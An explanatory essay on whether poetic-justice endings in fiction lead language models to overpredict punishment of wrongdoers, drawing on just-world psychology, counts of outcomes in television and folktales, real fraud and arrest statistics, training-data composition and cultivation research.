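# Do just-world endings in fiction distort what language models learn about consequences?

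## The question and the ideas it rests on

In a just-world ending, which critics also call poetic justice, wrongdoers come to harm and the virtuous do well. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include a good deal of fiction. If wrongdoers are punished more reliably in fiction than in life, a model might learn that pattern and reproduce it in answers about real people. It might equally learn to distinguish fiction from factual writing such as court reports. No study appears to have tested the whole path from stories in the training text to a model's answers.

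In Charles Dickens's *David Copperfield*, the clerk Uriah Heep cheats his employer for years until his own assistant exposes him, and near the end of the book he is in prison, sentenced to transportation for life. In *Who Believes in a Just World?*, the psychologists Rubin and Peplau (1975) thought American television punished wrongdoers so predictably that they wished producers would occasionally let an embezzler "escape to a life of luxury on the Riviera".

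Real fraud is punished less reliably than fraud in stories with just-world endings. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, asked its members about the largest workplace fraud each had recently investigated. Across the 2,402 cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators. They referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction, so roughly 39% of all the cases led to one. Owners and executives received no internal punishment in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for ordinary employees. Punishment is harsher for people who are sentenced in U.S. federal court. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Theft, Property Destruction & Fraud* reports a prison rate of 75% and an average sentence of 23 months for fiscal year 2025. For embezzlement and theft alone, *What Does Federal Economic Crime Really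 Look Like?* (Semisch, 2019) reports an average of 14 months in fiscal year 2017. None of these figures include undetected fraud.

Suppose somebody asks a language model what will probably happen to a bookkeeper who has been stealing from a small firm. The model's training text included Dickens, court reports and newspaper stories about arrests. Its answer may be that she will almost certainly end up in court, or it may be closer to the fraud examiners' figures. Nobody could tell from a single answer which kind of text was responsible.

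### The belief in a just world

Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in people since the 1960s. They call it just-world belief, the belief that people generally get what they deserve. Melvin Lerner argued that people hold this belief because they need it, since someone who thought effort and good conduct had no effect on what followed could hardly plan anything. An innocent person's suffering then threatens the belief, and one way to remove the threat is to decide that the person was less innocent or less likeable than they seemed.

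Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, tested this on 72 female undergraduates at the University of Kentucky who thought they had come to study emotional cues. On a monitor, they watched another student try to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and receive what looked like painful electric shocks for her mistakes. She was an accomplice, the shocks were fake, and the ten-minute scene was on videotape. The experimenters then told one group that a second session of shocks would follow. Another group voted to move the victim to a session in which she would earn money, and learned that the vote had passed. A third group voted the same way but did not hear the result, and a fourth heard that the experiment was over. In the "martyr" group, the victim had at first refused to take part, and agreed only so that the observers could get their course credit.

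Each student rated the victim on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable, and the experimenters subtracted the student's earlier rating of herself. The victim who was about to earn money scored −5.07. The one who faced more shocks scored −25.78, and the martyr, who had suffered for the observers' sake, scored lowest, at −34.00. Students who had voted to rescue the victim but did not yet know the outcome still rated her at −25.18.

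The gap in ratings between the paid victim and the one facing more shocks was statistically reliable, but the gap between the victim facing more shocks and the one whose experiment had ended (−12.85) was not. Later summaries can omit this distinction. The groups were also small, with 9 to 14 students each. The most telling result may be that students whose written comments condemned the experiment rated the victim at −5.16, while those who wrote something favourable about it rated her at −24.35. Lerner and Simmons took this to mean that an observer blames either the situation or the sufferer, but kinder students may simply have objected to the shocks and also thought well of the woman who received them.

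Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 55 studies with 5,947 participants and found that people thought worse of the more unjustly treated victim by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. This is a small effect and probably an overestimate, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. The effect was larger when participants watched someone apparently suffer in front of them than when they read about it. The studies with vivid presentations were also older, so changing social norms could have explained the difference, but in two new experiments Dawtry and colleagues found that more emotionally powerful presentations did make people judge victims more harshly. This matters for testing language models because the obvious method is to use matched vignettes, short written scenarios that are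 identical except for one feature, and the human effect is weakest with written vignettes.

Children show a blunter form of the belief, that a fault brings about its own punishment. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called this immanent justice. He told children about a boy who disobeys his mother and later falls into a stream by accident. Rubin and Peplau report that 86% of the six-year-olds saw the fall as a punishment, against 34% of children aged 11 and 12. *Getting "Just Deserts" or Seeing the "Silver Lining"* describes the same reasoning in adults, who may treat a person's earlier misdeeds as the cause of a present misfortune. *Why and when suffering increases the perceived likelihood of fortuitous rewards* gives the example of people who blame a hurricane or a tsunami on the sins of its victims. *Maternal belief in a just world and moral commentary* cites a hopeful version, the thought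 that if you hand in lost property to the police, something good will happen to you someday.

Some of this reasoning goes from an outcome back to a fault, as in the tsunami case and the students' low opinion of the woman in the shock experiment. In the embezzler's case, it goes from a fault to an outcome. A model could make errors in one direction but not the other, so its forecasts and its judgements of people need separate tests.

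Where the belief comes from also bears on whether a model could have anything like it. Lerner thought the belief met a need. Hafer and Bègue (2005), in *Experimental Research on Just-World Theory*, summarise his theory as the claim that evidence of injustice threatens people, who have several strategies for reducing the threat. Rubin and Peplau also pointed to teaching, such as stories in which Cinderella marries the prince and Pinocchio's nose grows when he lies, and parents who tell a child who has fallen over that it serves him right. Both explanations may be true of children. Only teaching has an obvious counterpart in a language model, because the model has no long-term plans to protect but its training text certainly includes Cinderella.

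### Stated and unstated belief

Rubin and Peplau measured belief in a just world with a questionnaire, the Just World Scale. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "By and large, people deserve what they get", and with opposing ones, such as that good deeds often go unrewarded. Among college students, scores correlated with church or synagogue attendance (0.42, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with submissiveness to authority (0.56). They correlated more weakly with blaming women for their inferior position in society (0.31) or black people for theirs (0.21), and not reliably with blaming the poor.

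Several of the statements are factual claims. For example, a respondent who correctly says that careful drivers get hurt less often than careless ones is scored as believing in a just world. Later scales dropped the statements about injustice after psychologists concluded that belief in an unjust world needed its own measure. The two most widely used, the General Belief in a Just World Scale of 1987 and a 1996 scale about justice for other people, contain only statements that the world is fair. Newer scales have separate statements about whether the world is fair to the respondent.

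A questionnaire records what people are willing to say. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (2019) notes that blaming victims breaks a social norm in several countries, so respondents may avoid blaming them openly and do so in subtler ways. According to Dawtry and colleagues, Lerner's own explanation was that a written description gives people time to reflect, and they then answer as they think a rational and sympathetic person should. Watching someone in pain live on a screen stirs emotion and leaves less time to reflect, so people react more quickly and defend their belief in a just world. Earlier experiments that Dawtry and colleagues discuss fit this account. People judged victims more harshly when comparing them with someone else, such as the average student, than when rating them on their own, presumably because a comparison makes the blame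 less obvious. In *Merecimiento implícito*, Modesto and Pilati tried to measure the unspoken belief with an implicit association test, which infers a belief from how fast people sort words into paired categories.

Somebody who says that victims do not deserve their fate may sincerely believe it. But the gap between people's answers and their reactions is a reason for caution when giving questionnaires to language models, whose makers train them to give considerate replies. A low score may mostly reflect that training and reveal very little about what the same model would forecast for the bookkeeper.

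### How a language model gets its answers

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. A program gives the model a stretch of text from a very large collection, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. It repeats this an enormous number of times, treating novels, court judgments and forum posts the same way. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If given the first page of a crime novel, it generates more of the story.

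Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and rules. According to one account, in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), pretraining teaches a model many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", which has its own goals, beliefs and values. If so, a just-world skew could come from the stories used in pretraining, or from the choice in post-training of a kind, upright character, who may be prone to saying that honesty is rewarded. Tests on finished assistants alone cannot distinguish these two sources, which is why base models matter to the question.

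### Three claims that can fail separately

The suspicion that fiction misleads language models contains three claims:

1. Stories show wrongdoers coming to harm, and the virtuous doing well, more often than happens in life.
2. Models carry this pattern over from fiction into their answers to factual questions. The name for this is leakage.
3. As a result, the answers are wrong about reality by an amount that somebody can measure.

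Counting can settle whether fiction punishes wrongdoing more often than life does, and the answer may differ from one wrong to another. Even if fiction does so for embezzlement, that pattern need not leak into a model's predictions about real cases. Text usually carries signs of its genre (a court report and a thriller rarely open in the same way), and training that favours accurate prediction also favours using those signs.

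Leakage can also occur without causing an error. Novels might push a model's estimate of the embezzler's risk up while newspaper stories about unpunished bankers push it down by the same amount, so that the estimate is accurate only because the two influences cancel out. A model could also overrate the risk without any leakage from fiction, because court reports and news of arrests describe the people who got caught. Non-fiction can moralise too. Rubin and Peplau noticed that newspaper features on lottery winners often dwelt on the winners' hard work and good deeds, as though these had helped them win. An error in the expected direction therefore doesn't prove that fiction caused it.

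### Measuring the error

A language model can be asked to finish a story, forecast real events or make a moral judgement, and only the forecast can be contradicted by facts. Suppose the request is to finish a story about a bookkeeper who steals. An ending in which she is arrested fits the genre, but it does not show what the model would predict for a real bookkeeper. If the model is asked what will probably happen to a real one, records can show its answer to be wrong. If it is asked what she deserves, "prison" may be too harsh or too lenient, but conviction rates cannot refute it. The prompt "What happens to the bookkeeper?" could be read as a request for a story or for a forecast, so an experimenter who uses it will not know which one the model has supplied.

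For forecasts, two quantities make the hypothesis testable. The moral outcome difference is how much likelier a bad outcome is after a wrongful act than after a comparable right act, in percentage points. With P(A | B) for the probability of A given B:

moral outcome difference = P(bad outcome | wrongful act) − P(bad outcome | comparable right act)

Distortion is the model's predicted moral outcome difference minus the real one, for the same kind of act:

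distortion = predicted moral outcome difference − real moral outcome difference

In an invented example, two bookkeepers each find a way to take money from their firm. One takes it and the other reports the loophole. The bad outcome is losing the job within two years. If a model puts the thief's risk at 80% and the honest bookkeeper's at 10%, its predicted difference is 70 points. If the real risks are 45% and 15%, the real difference is 30 points and the distortion is +40 points.

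The comparison with the honest bookkeeper distinguishes moralism from general pessimism. A model that put the two risks at 65% and 35% would be 20 points too pessimistic about both people, but its distortion would be zero. The distortion is positive when the forecasts describe a more just world than the real one, and negative when they describe a less just one. An accurate model would still give the two bookkeepers different risks, because stealing from an employer does raise the risk of dismissal. A model that gave both the same risk would have a distortion of −30.

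The real half of the formula is harder to fill in because it depends heavily on which outcome is chosen and who is counted. By ACFE's figures, a known fraudster has a 68% risk of dismissal and about a 39% risk of conviction. If investigators identified only half of all embezzlers, and the rest went free, the risk of conviction would drop below 20%. A model that answered "60%" would then be a little too low for dismissal among known fraudsters, but about three times too high for conviction among all embezzlers.

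## Counting how often wrongdoing is punished, in stories and in life

A researcher can calculate the moral outcome difference for stories as for life, by counting cases. Wrongdoing is easier to detect in stories, where few cases go unnoticed because the reader normally learns about an embezzlement even if no other character does. It is harder to decide which stories to count, which characters did wrong, and whether they ended badly.

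### How to count endings

The choice of stories determines what the result applies to. Rhineberger-Dunn, Briggs and Rader (2017), in *The CSI Effect, DNA Discourse, And Popular Crime Dramas*, sampled every fourth episode of *CSI*, *Law & Order: SVU*, *Criminal Minds* and *Without a Trace*, 117 episodes in all. Those episodes fairly represent the four American crime series, but not other fiction. To learn what stories a language model was trained on, a researcher would ideally sample the training text itself, where an amateur's web serial may take up as much room as a bestseller.

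Coders then read or watch each story and fill in a form for each important character. They need a written rule for what counts as a wrongful act, such as taking somebody's property by deceit, and another for what counts as a bad outcome, such as death, prison or the loss of a job. The rule for the act should not mention the ending. The students in Lerner and Simmons's experiment thought less of a woman when they believed she would go on suffering, and coders may judge a theft more harshly if they know the thief later drowned. One remedy is to have some coders judge the acts with the last chapter removed, while others record only the outcomes.

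Coders will agree more easily on what happened to a character than on what the story teaches. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected 588 morals from readers of 14 plot summaries, each translated into 14 languages. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, morals from two readers of the same story averaged 0.42 if they read it in different languages, and only about 0.01 higher if they read it in the same language. One reader of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have food should share it, but both would agree that the ant refuses to share.

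Agreement between coders needs a correction for luck. If two coders put 90% of the characters in the same category, some of that agreement would have occurred had they both been guessing. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half of the characters end badly, two coders guessing at random in those proportions would agree half the time, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If 90% of the characters end badly, they would agree 82% of the time, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. Correcting for chance matters with just-world endings because a coder who marked every villain "punished" without watching the programme would usually be right.

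Suppose that the coders find 200 characters who did wrong and 200 who faced a similar choice and did right, and that 150 of the wrongdoers and 50 of the others end badly.

moral outcome difference in the stories = 150/200 − 50/200 = 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points

With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points either way, and probably more if many of the characters come from the same few stories. Random coding mistakes shrink the measured difference between the two rates. If the coders put one character in ten into the wrong moral group, the rates become 70% and 30%, and a true difference of 50 points is measured as 40.

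The choice of comparison group can matter more than any of this. Imagine a hundred episodes of a detective series, each with one murderer, one victim and two innocent suspects. The detective catches 90 of the murderers. If the coders compare the murderers with the suspects, none of whom is punished or killed, the difference is 90 percentage points. If they also count the victims as innocent, a third of the innocent are dead and the difference falls to 57 points. Strictly, neither comparison is right, since a victim has done nothing comparable to the murder. A character who had the same motive and held back would be a better comparison, but detective stories seldom follow such people to the end.

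Coding stories by hand is slow. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) describes how researchers now prompt language models to classify stories at low cost. For this question, though, a model that has learned to predict harm to villains might also label an ambiguous ending as harmful to them. People would have to check a sample of the labels, and somebody would have to verify that they did the work themselves. Wu and Piper discarded about 12% of the morals submitted by their paid readers because the text looked too much like a chatbot's.

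### Solved cases and unpunished scenes on television

Television crime drama comes close to a world in which nobody gets away with anything. Estep and MacDonald (1984), in *How Prime-Time Crime Evolved on TV, 1976 to 1983*, watched 50, 49 and 30 crime shows from three American seasons between 1976 and 1981 and found that almost nine in ten crimes were solved. Rhineberger-Dunn, Briggs and Rader (2016), in *Clearing Crime In Prime-Time*, compared four later dramas with national figures and found that fictional investigators still clear offences at much higher rates than real police do. (Police usually clear an offence by arresting and charging somebody.) Several case features that predict clearance in real life did not predict it in the dramas.

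The gap between drama and life depends heavily on the crime, however. In the years that Estep and MacDonald studied, American police cleared more than 70% of murders but fewer than one in five burglaries. A drama in which police solved 90% of both would have overstated their success by less than 20 percentage points for murder and more than 70 for burglary. Soulliere (2003), in *Prime-Time Crime*, counted 113 crimes in 63 episodes of *Law and Order*, *The Practice* and *NYPD Blue* from the 1999–2000 season. Of these, 80% were violent crimes, especially murders, 7% were property crimes and 3% were white-collar crimes.

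Only about three of the 113 crimes in Soulliere's count (3 per cent) are crimes like the bookkeeper's embezzlement, too few to estimate how often crime drama punishes them. If stories do lead models to expect that embezzlers will go to prison, the models must be learning this from other kinds of fiction or generalising from how stories treat murderers.

A much larger count, the National Television Violence Study, seems to point the other way. It sampled American programmes in the 1990s and, according to Education Week (1998), concluded that most of the violence in dramas, comedies, films and cartoons goes unpunished. Kunkel (2007), one of the researchers who led the study, told a U.S. Senate committee in *The Effects of Television Violence on Children* that it was widely recognised as the largest scientific study of media violence.

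Hwang (2001), in *Violence on American Television*, used the third year of the study's data to compare violence by good and bad characters. The data covered 2,750 programmes from 23 channels between October 1996 and June 1997. Fifty-six students, each trained for about 60 hours, coded the programmes, classing characters as good if they considered other people's needs and bad if they acted mainly out of self-interest. Their median agreement on this was 0.74, lower than on whether a violent act was justified (0.91). Some punishment appeared in the scene for 38.9% of the 7,200 violent acts by bad characters and 41.4% of the 4,731 by good characters.

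At face value, that is a moral outcome difference of −2.5 points, meaning good characters fared slightly worse, although Hwang considered any gap under five points too small to matter. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because for good characters, the share of acts in scenes with punishment and the share in scenes with neither punishment nor reward add up to more than 100%.

There are better reasons not to read this as evidence that television treats good and bad characters alike. The coding used in Hwang's comparison recorded whether a scene contained any punishment, not who received it, so a hero and a villain who fought in the same scene received the same entry. "Punishment" covered remorse and a colleague's disapproval as well as arrest. The coders looked for it only in the violent scene and the scenes next to it, so a villain who shoots a guard in the opening minutes and goes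 to prison in the last five would count as unpunished for the shooting. The acts also differed morally, since the plot justified 64% of the good characters' violence and 5% of the bad characters'. Hwang also cites an older count, Potter and Ware's 1987 study of two weeks of network prime time, in which 92% of heroes' violent acts brought them a reward.

Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla (2019), in *The Cultivation of Idealistic Moral Expectations*, explain how both findings can be true. They cite a distinction between levels of a narrative, since a wrong that goes unpunished at first may be punished by the end. In the traditional plot of a crime drama, a crime upsets the social order, and the police restore it by finding the culprit, who must stay free for a long stretch of the story. A researcher will therefore find mostly impunity when sampling scenes from the same programmes whose endings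 show mostly justice. The just-world hypothesis concerns endings, but a language model learns from the whole text of a story, including the part before the culprit is caught.

### Films and folktales

Outside crime drama, unhappy endings are fairly common. For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected Wikipedia summaries of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out the most famous, and had GPT-4 write stories from the same starting points. Sixteen annotators with training in literature or story analysis sorted a sample of both sets into seven arcs by how the main character's fortunes rose and fell. Their agreement was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.62. Almost a quarter of the human-written plots were either a steady fall ("riches to rags", 14.6%) or a fall, a recovery and a final fall ("Oedipus", 9.3%),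 and plots with a rise followed by a fall would add to that share. Only 4.4% were a steady rise from rags to riches. The most common arc was "man in a hole", in which the character gets into trouble and then out of it.

These arcs track characters' fortunes but not whether they deserve them. Films about a crooked banker and an honest farmer who each lose everything have the same arc, though only the banker's has a just-world ending. Even so, the figures limit how far we can claim that films simply end well. To calculate a moral outcome difference from them, coders would have to return to the same summaries and record what each main character had done.

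Folktales are the place where one might most expect justice, and the largest count did not find much of it. Michalopoulos and Xue (2021), in *Folklore*, used a catalogue of motifs, the recurring episodes from which folktales are built, covering 958 ethnic groups. They picked out 281 motifs whose descriptions mention cheating or trickery, and about 15 online workers classified each one. In 224 of them, somebody behaved antisocially. The trickster succeeded in 46% of these and failed or suffered punishment in 36%, while in about a fifth the workers could not tell. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because tied votes put some motifs in two categories.)

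Tricksters were punished more often than not in the folklore of Denmark, the Netherlands and Sri Lanka, but usually went unpunished in that of Togo, Angola and Haiti. Michalopoulos and Xue counted a trickster as unpunished whenever the tale did not mention a punishment, which biases the count towards impunity. The trickster is also often the hero, a small animal who outwits a large and greedy one. The coding scheme records his victory as successful antisocial behaviour, even though an audience may well regard it as just.

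Hunter-gatherers' stories are often about how to behave, but they don't always punish characters who behave badly. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, classified 89 stories from seven forager societies and found that about 70% concerned social behaviour. They reproduce four stories from the Agta of the Philippines. In one, the animals trick a murderous giant into a cave full of bees and ants, and he dies. In another, a winged ant decides that the other ants are no longer her friends and tries to join the birds, wasps and butterflies, who turn her away. When she comes back, the ants welcome her and make her their queen.

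### Why wrongdoers tend to lose in stories

The English critic Thomas Rymer introduced the phrase "poetical justice" in the 1670s. He thought playwrights had a duty to punish the wicked because real life often fails to, and he later attacked *Othello* for letting an innocent woman die over a handkerchief. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote *King Lear* so that Lear survives and his loyal daughter Cordelia marries, and theatres preferred this version for about 150 years. Joseph Addison objected in 1711 that the rule had no basis in experience, because "good and evil happen alike to all men on this side the grave". Their disagreement was about the moral outcome difference. Addison put it at zero in real life, which police figures show is too low, and Rymer wanted it to be close to 100 points on stage.

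The major Hollywood studios made the rule binding through the Production Code, which they adopted in 1930 and enforced from 1934 until the 1960s. The Code forbade films to win the audience's sympathy for crime, and in practice a murderer could not go free at the end. Studios complied in two ways that a coder would have to treat differently. One was to add a punishment. In the stage version of *The Bad Seed*, a murderous little girl survives, but in the 1956 film lightning kills her. The other was to remove the murder. In Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca*, the husband has shot his first wife and escapes the law. In Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 film he still escapes, but her death is an accident, so coders would have no unpunished murderer to count.

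Crime dramas continued to end with an arrest after the Code lapsed. One possible reason, based on the psychologist Dolf Zillmann's disposition theory, is that audiences enjoy such endings. According to the theory, viewers like characters whose conduct they approve of, hope that those characters will prosper and the others will suffer, and enjoy a story more when this happens. Hwang describes a 1977 experiment by Zillmann and Cantor in which children saw a short film with a kind, neutral or malicious main character, and liked the kind one more than the malicious one. That result supports only the theory's claim about which characters viewers like. Zillmann and Bryant had tested the claim about enjoyment in 1975, by showing children versions of a fairy tale in which the punishment was too mild, fair or too harsh. Seven- and eight-year-olds enjoyed the version with the fair punishment most,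 whereas four-year-olds enjoyed the story more the harsher the punishment was.

If the theory is right, the convention depends on whom the audience likes, and audiences sometimes like characters who break the law. Bilandzic and colleagues discuss the series *Dexter*, whose hero murders criminals who have escaped the courts. If murder counts as wrongdoing, the series shows a wrongdoer going free for years, but by the viewers' standards it may show justice done every week. A coding scheme has to choose one of these standards. Counting murder as wrongdoing is better for testing a model's forecasts, because real police would arrest Dexter.

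Tragedy, noir and literary realism break the convention in different ways. In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, the treacherous Edmund and the cruel sisters Goneril and Regan all die, as Rymer would have wished, but Cordelia's death lowers the moral outcome difference. Much of the film noir of the 1940s, which had to satisfy the Code, also punishes the wicked without sparing their victims. In *Double Indemnity* (1944), two lovers kill a man for the insurance on his life and later shoot each other. After the Code ended, the wicked could win outright, as the murderous tycoon does in *Chinatown* (1974). Nineteenth-century novelists had no such code to satisfy. At the end of Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, the moneylender who ruined Emma is doing well, and the pompous pharmacist has just received the Legion of Honour.

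### What happens to real offenders

A count of punishments in stories can show exaggeration only when compared with the real rate for the same kind of act. Crimes are the best-documented kind of wrongdoing, but even their rate depends on which offences are counted. *How Effective Are Police?* (Baughman, 2020) compares American arrests in 2006 with both the offences known to police and a larger estimate that includes unreported ones.

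| Offence | Share reported to police | Arrests per 100 reported offences | Arrests per 100 estimated offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 56% | 58.9 | 33.1 |
| Robbery | 54% | 32.6 | 17.7 |
| Motor vehicle theft | over 100% | 12.7 | 13.9 |
| Rape and sexual assault | 30% | 30.5 | 9.0 |
| Burglary | 55% | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Larceny-theft | 41% | 18.6 | 7.6 |

The impossible figure for motor vehicle theft arises because the two totals come from different sources. The police recorded more stolen vehicles than the estimated total.

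Arrests are an imperfect measure of solved crimes. Baughman's figures show about 90 arrests for every 100 murders, yet American police cleared only about 61% of murders that year. One reason for the gap is that police may arrest several people for one killing. With burglary, by contrast, one arrest may account for several break-ins. Arrests also don't always lead to convictions, and some of those arrested were innocent.

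For a single burglary, then, the real moral outcome difference for arrest is around 9 points, if the burglar's honest neighbour has almost no chance of arrest for the same thing. A story in which the police catch the burglar nine times out of ten looks wildly unrealistic by comparison. But the police count offences and a story follows a person. If a burglar breaks into 20 houses with an 8.6% risk of arrest each time, and each risk is independent of the others, the chance of at least one arrest is

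1 − (1 − 0.086)²⁰ ≈ 83%

The assumptions are crude, since skilled burglars run a lower risk than clumsy ones and police watch known offenders more closely. Still, it is reasonable to expect a career burglar to be arrested eventually, even though any particular burglary is unlikely to lead to an arrest. Anyone testing a language model's forecasts therefore has to specify whether a question is about a single burglary or a whole career.

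Business fraud is harder to count because much of it is never discovered. The fraud examiners' figures on dismissals and convictions cover only known cases of theft from employers. In 2023, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how much fraud by large companies goes undetected. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, because these companies came under unusually close scrutiny. By comparing how much fraud was discovered at these companies and at others, they estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is detected in normal times. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with. It also assumes that the extra scrutiny uncovered all of their fraud. If it missed some, the true detection rate is even lower.

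### When doing right costs money, and when it pays

These figures all concern the punishment of wrongdoing, but forecasts about honest people need a baseline too, and there reality differs even more from stories. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed their own firms and were publicly named, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. These are the employees' own accounts of prominent cases, so the figure does not apply to every worker who reports a false expense claim.

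For this kind of act, the moral outcome difference may well be negative. The comparable wrongful act is knowing about the fraud and saying nothing, and a colleague who did that quite possibly kept his job, at least until the fraud came out. A model that predicted equal risks for both people would then have a positive distortion, even though it predicted no reward for honesty.

The evidence on kindness and income is mixed. Judge, Livingston and Hurst reported in 2012 that less agreeable people earned more, and that the gap was larger among men. Agreeableness combines warmth with a reluctance to quarrel, so agreeable people may earn less partly because they don't haggle over pay, which has little to do with morality. Eriksson and colleagues measured something closer to moral conduct in 2020. Using surveys from the United States and Europe, they found that generous people tended to have higher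 incomes than selfish ones, though moderately generous people had the highest. The data are observational, so the reason may be that secure, well-paid people find it easier to be generous.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked people what they expected, and most expected selfish people to earn more. On this question, most people thought the world was less just than it is. A language model that learned this belief would have a negative distortion about generosity, even if it had a positive one about burglary. Averaging over many kinds of acts could hide both distortions.

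In real life, the difference in outcomes between good and bad conduct varies widely with the kind of act. The case that fiction exaggerates this difference is strongest for crimes that police rarely solve, if stories about those crimes usually end in capture. The case is weaker for murder and may be wrong for cheating in folktales.

### How much of the training text is fiction

Even a strong convention in fiction would matter little if training text contained almost no fiction. The developers of the best-known models now publish very little about their training text, so most available figures are old or come from open projects. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that two collections of books supplied 16% of the training mix for GPT-3. In the Pile, an open collection that the research group EleutherAI released the same year, a large set of modern books made up about 12% of the text, older books from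 Project Gutenberg about 2%, and film and television subtitles about 1.5%. Gutenberg books made up about 0.2% of Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion word pieces from the Allen Institute for AI.

None of these figures is the share of fiction. Biographies, textbooks and history in the book collections would lower that share, while the web pages that make up most of a typical collection would raise it because they include fan fiction, amateur serials and many plot summaries. Estimating it would require a classifier that recognises stories wherever they appear, and a decision about whether a film review that gives away the ending counts as fiction.

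The share of words may also be the wrong measure. A 100,000-word novel shows what finally happens to perhaps a dozen characters. Four hundred newspaper reports of 250 words each have the same total length, and many of them mention what happened to an offender. A collection with more words of fiction than of news could easily still contain more stated consequences from news.

News over-represents offenders who were caught, and it shares themes with fiction. Bilandzic and colleagues cite an analysis of Dutch prime-time television in which the restoration of order through law appeared in news and reality programmes as well as drama. History books include more wrongdoers who were never punished, such as Stalin, who died in power. Court opinions, which make up about 6% of the Pile, are more one-sided than any of these, because many come from appeals and the person appealing in a criminal case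 has usually already been convicted. A model that learned about crime only from such opinions might assign a higher probability to conviction than one that learned about it only from television.

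## What fiction does to people's belief in a just world

For half a century, researchers have studied how stories affect people's beliefs about the world. Most of this work concerns television rather than books, and most of it consists of surveys, which can show that viewing and belief are correlated but not why.

### The mean world

The American communication scholar George Gerbner began this line of research with cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to media moves people's beliefs about the world towards what the media show. Gerbner was less interested in any one programme than in what television repeats across all of them, such as crime. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, crime is at least ten times as common in American prime time as in real life. Gerbner's group found that heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to see the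 world as mean and dangerous, and to agree that "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". *Cultivation and the dual process of dangerous and competitive worldviews* (Abdallah and Jöckel, 2022) reports that researchers had published more than 600 studies related to the theory by 2015.

An early challenge to the finding came in 1979, when the psychologists Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald interviewed people in Toronto neighbourhoods with high and low crime rates. Heavy viewers were more afraid, but they also tended to live in the more dangerous neighbourhoods. Once Doob and Macdonald took this into account, the overall relationship between viewing and fear disappeared.

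Cultivation researchers distinguish two kinds of belief. First-order beliefs are estimates that somebody could check, such as the percentage of crimes that are violent. Second-order beliefs are general attitudes, such as distrust of strangers. In the psychologist L. J. Shrum's account, which Abdallah and Jöckel describe, people make first-order estimates on the spot from whatever examples come to mind, and a heavy viewer has many televised murders to remember. Second-order beliefs form during viewing and depend more on how absorbed the viewer is.

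Nearly all the research on fiction and justice concerns second-order beliefs, such as the belief that the world is just, rather than first-order beliefs, such as a forecast of what will happen to an embezzler. Someone who comes to agree more strongly that people get what they deserve may still give the same estimate of the embezzler's chance of prison, so these studies cannot be used to measure how much fiction distorts people's forecasts.

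### Surveys of viewers and readers

Television drama is full of danger, but the good characters usually win. In 2008 the psychologist Markus Appel therefore proposed that people who watch more fiction should believe more strongly in a just world, even if people who watch more television in general tend to see the world as mean. He tested this in two surveys, of 128 people in Germany and 387 in Austria. Respondents reported how many hours of television they watched and described their viewing of 19 genres, four of which were fiction: feature films, crime dramas, soap operas and other series. They also answered questions about how just and how frightening they thought the world was.

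As predicted, people who watched more fiction believed more strongly in a just world, and people who watched more television overall were more likely to find the world frightening, according to the psychology blog OnFiction. Among the German participants, mean-world beliefs also correlated with watching tabloid-style news, according to the abstract reprinted in *Does TV affect your view of the world?*.

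The two results are compatible. Hutson (2008), in *Happily Ever After*, reports that belief in a mean world and belief in a just world were uncorrelated, and Abdallah and Jöckel agree with Appel that a person can hold both. A weekly crime series may start every episode with a murder and end it with an arrest. Someone who took it as a guide to life would expect more harm to everybody, but also a larger moral outcome difference.

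Appel's samples were too small to detect a weak relationship. A simple correlation must reach about 0.17 among 128 people, or 0.10 among 387, to be statistically reliable. When Bilandzic and colleagues gave Appel's six questions about a just world to 520 German adults, belief correlated only 0.08 with total viewing time and 0.02 with watching crime drama. After they adjusted for age, gender, education, crime-drama viewing and absorption in stories, each extra hour of television a day was associated with about 0.06 of a point more belief on a scale from 1 to 7, a result on the borderline of statistical reliability.

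The result for crime drama fits the theory poorly, because television crime dramas punish wrongdoers so regularly. Viewers may not notice this as much as a researcher coding the programmes would. In a separate test, 291 people read a description of a just world and rated how typical it was of different programmes, again from 1 to 7. Crime series averaged 4.43 and television in general 4.10, both only a little above the midpoint. Bilandzic and colleagues suggest that just outcomes may be a feature of all kinds of stories, in which case people wouldn't need to watch crime drama in particular to pick up a belief in a just world.

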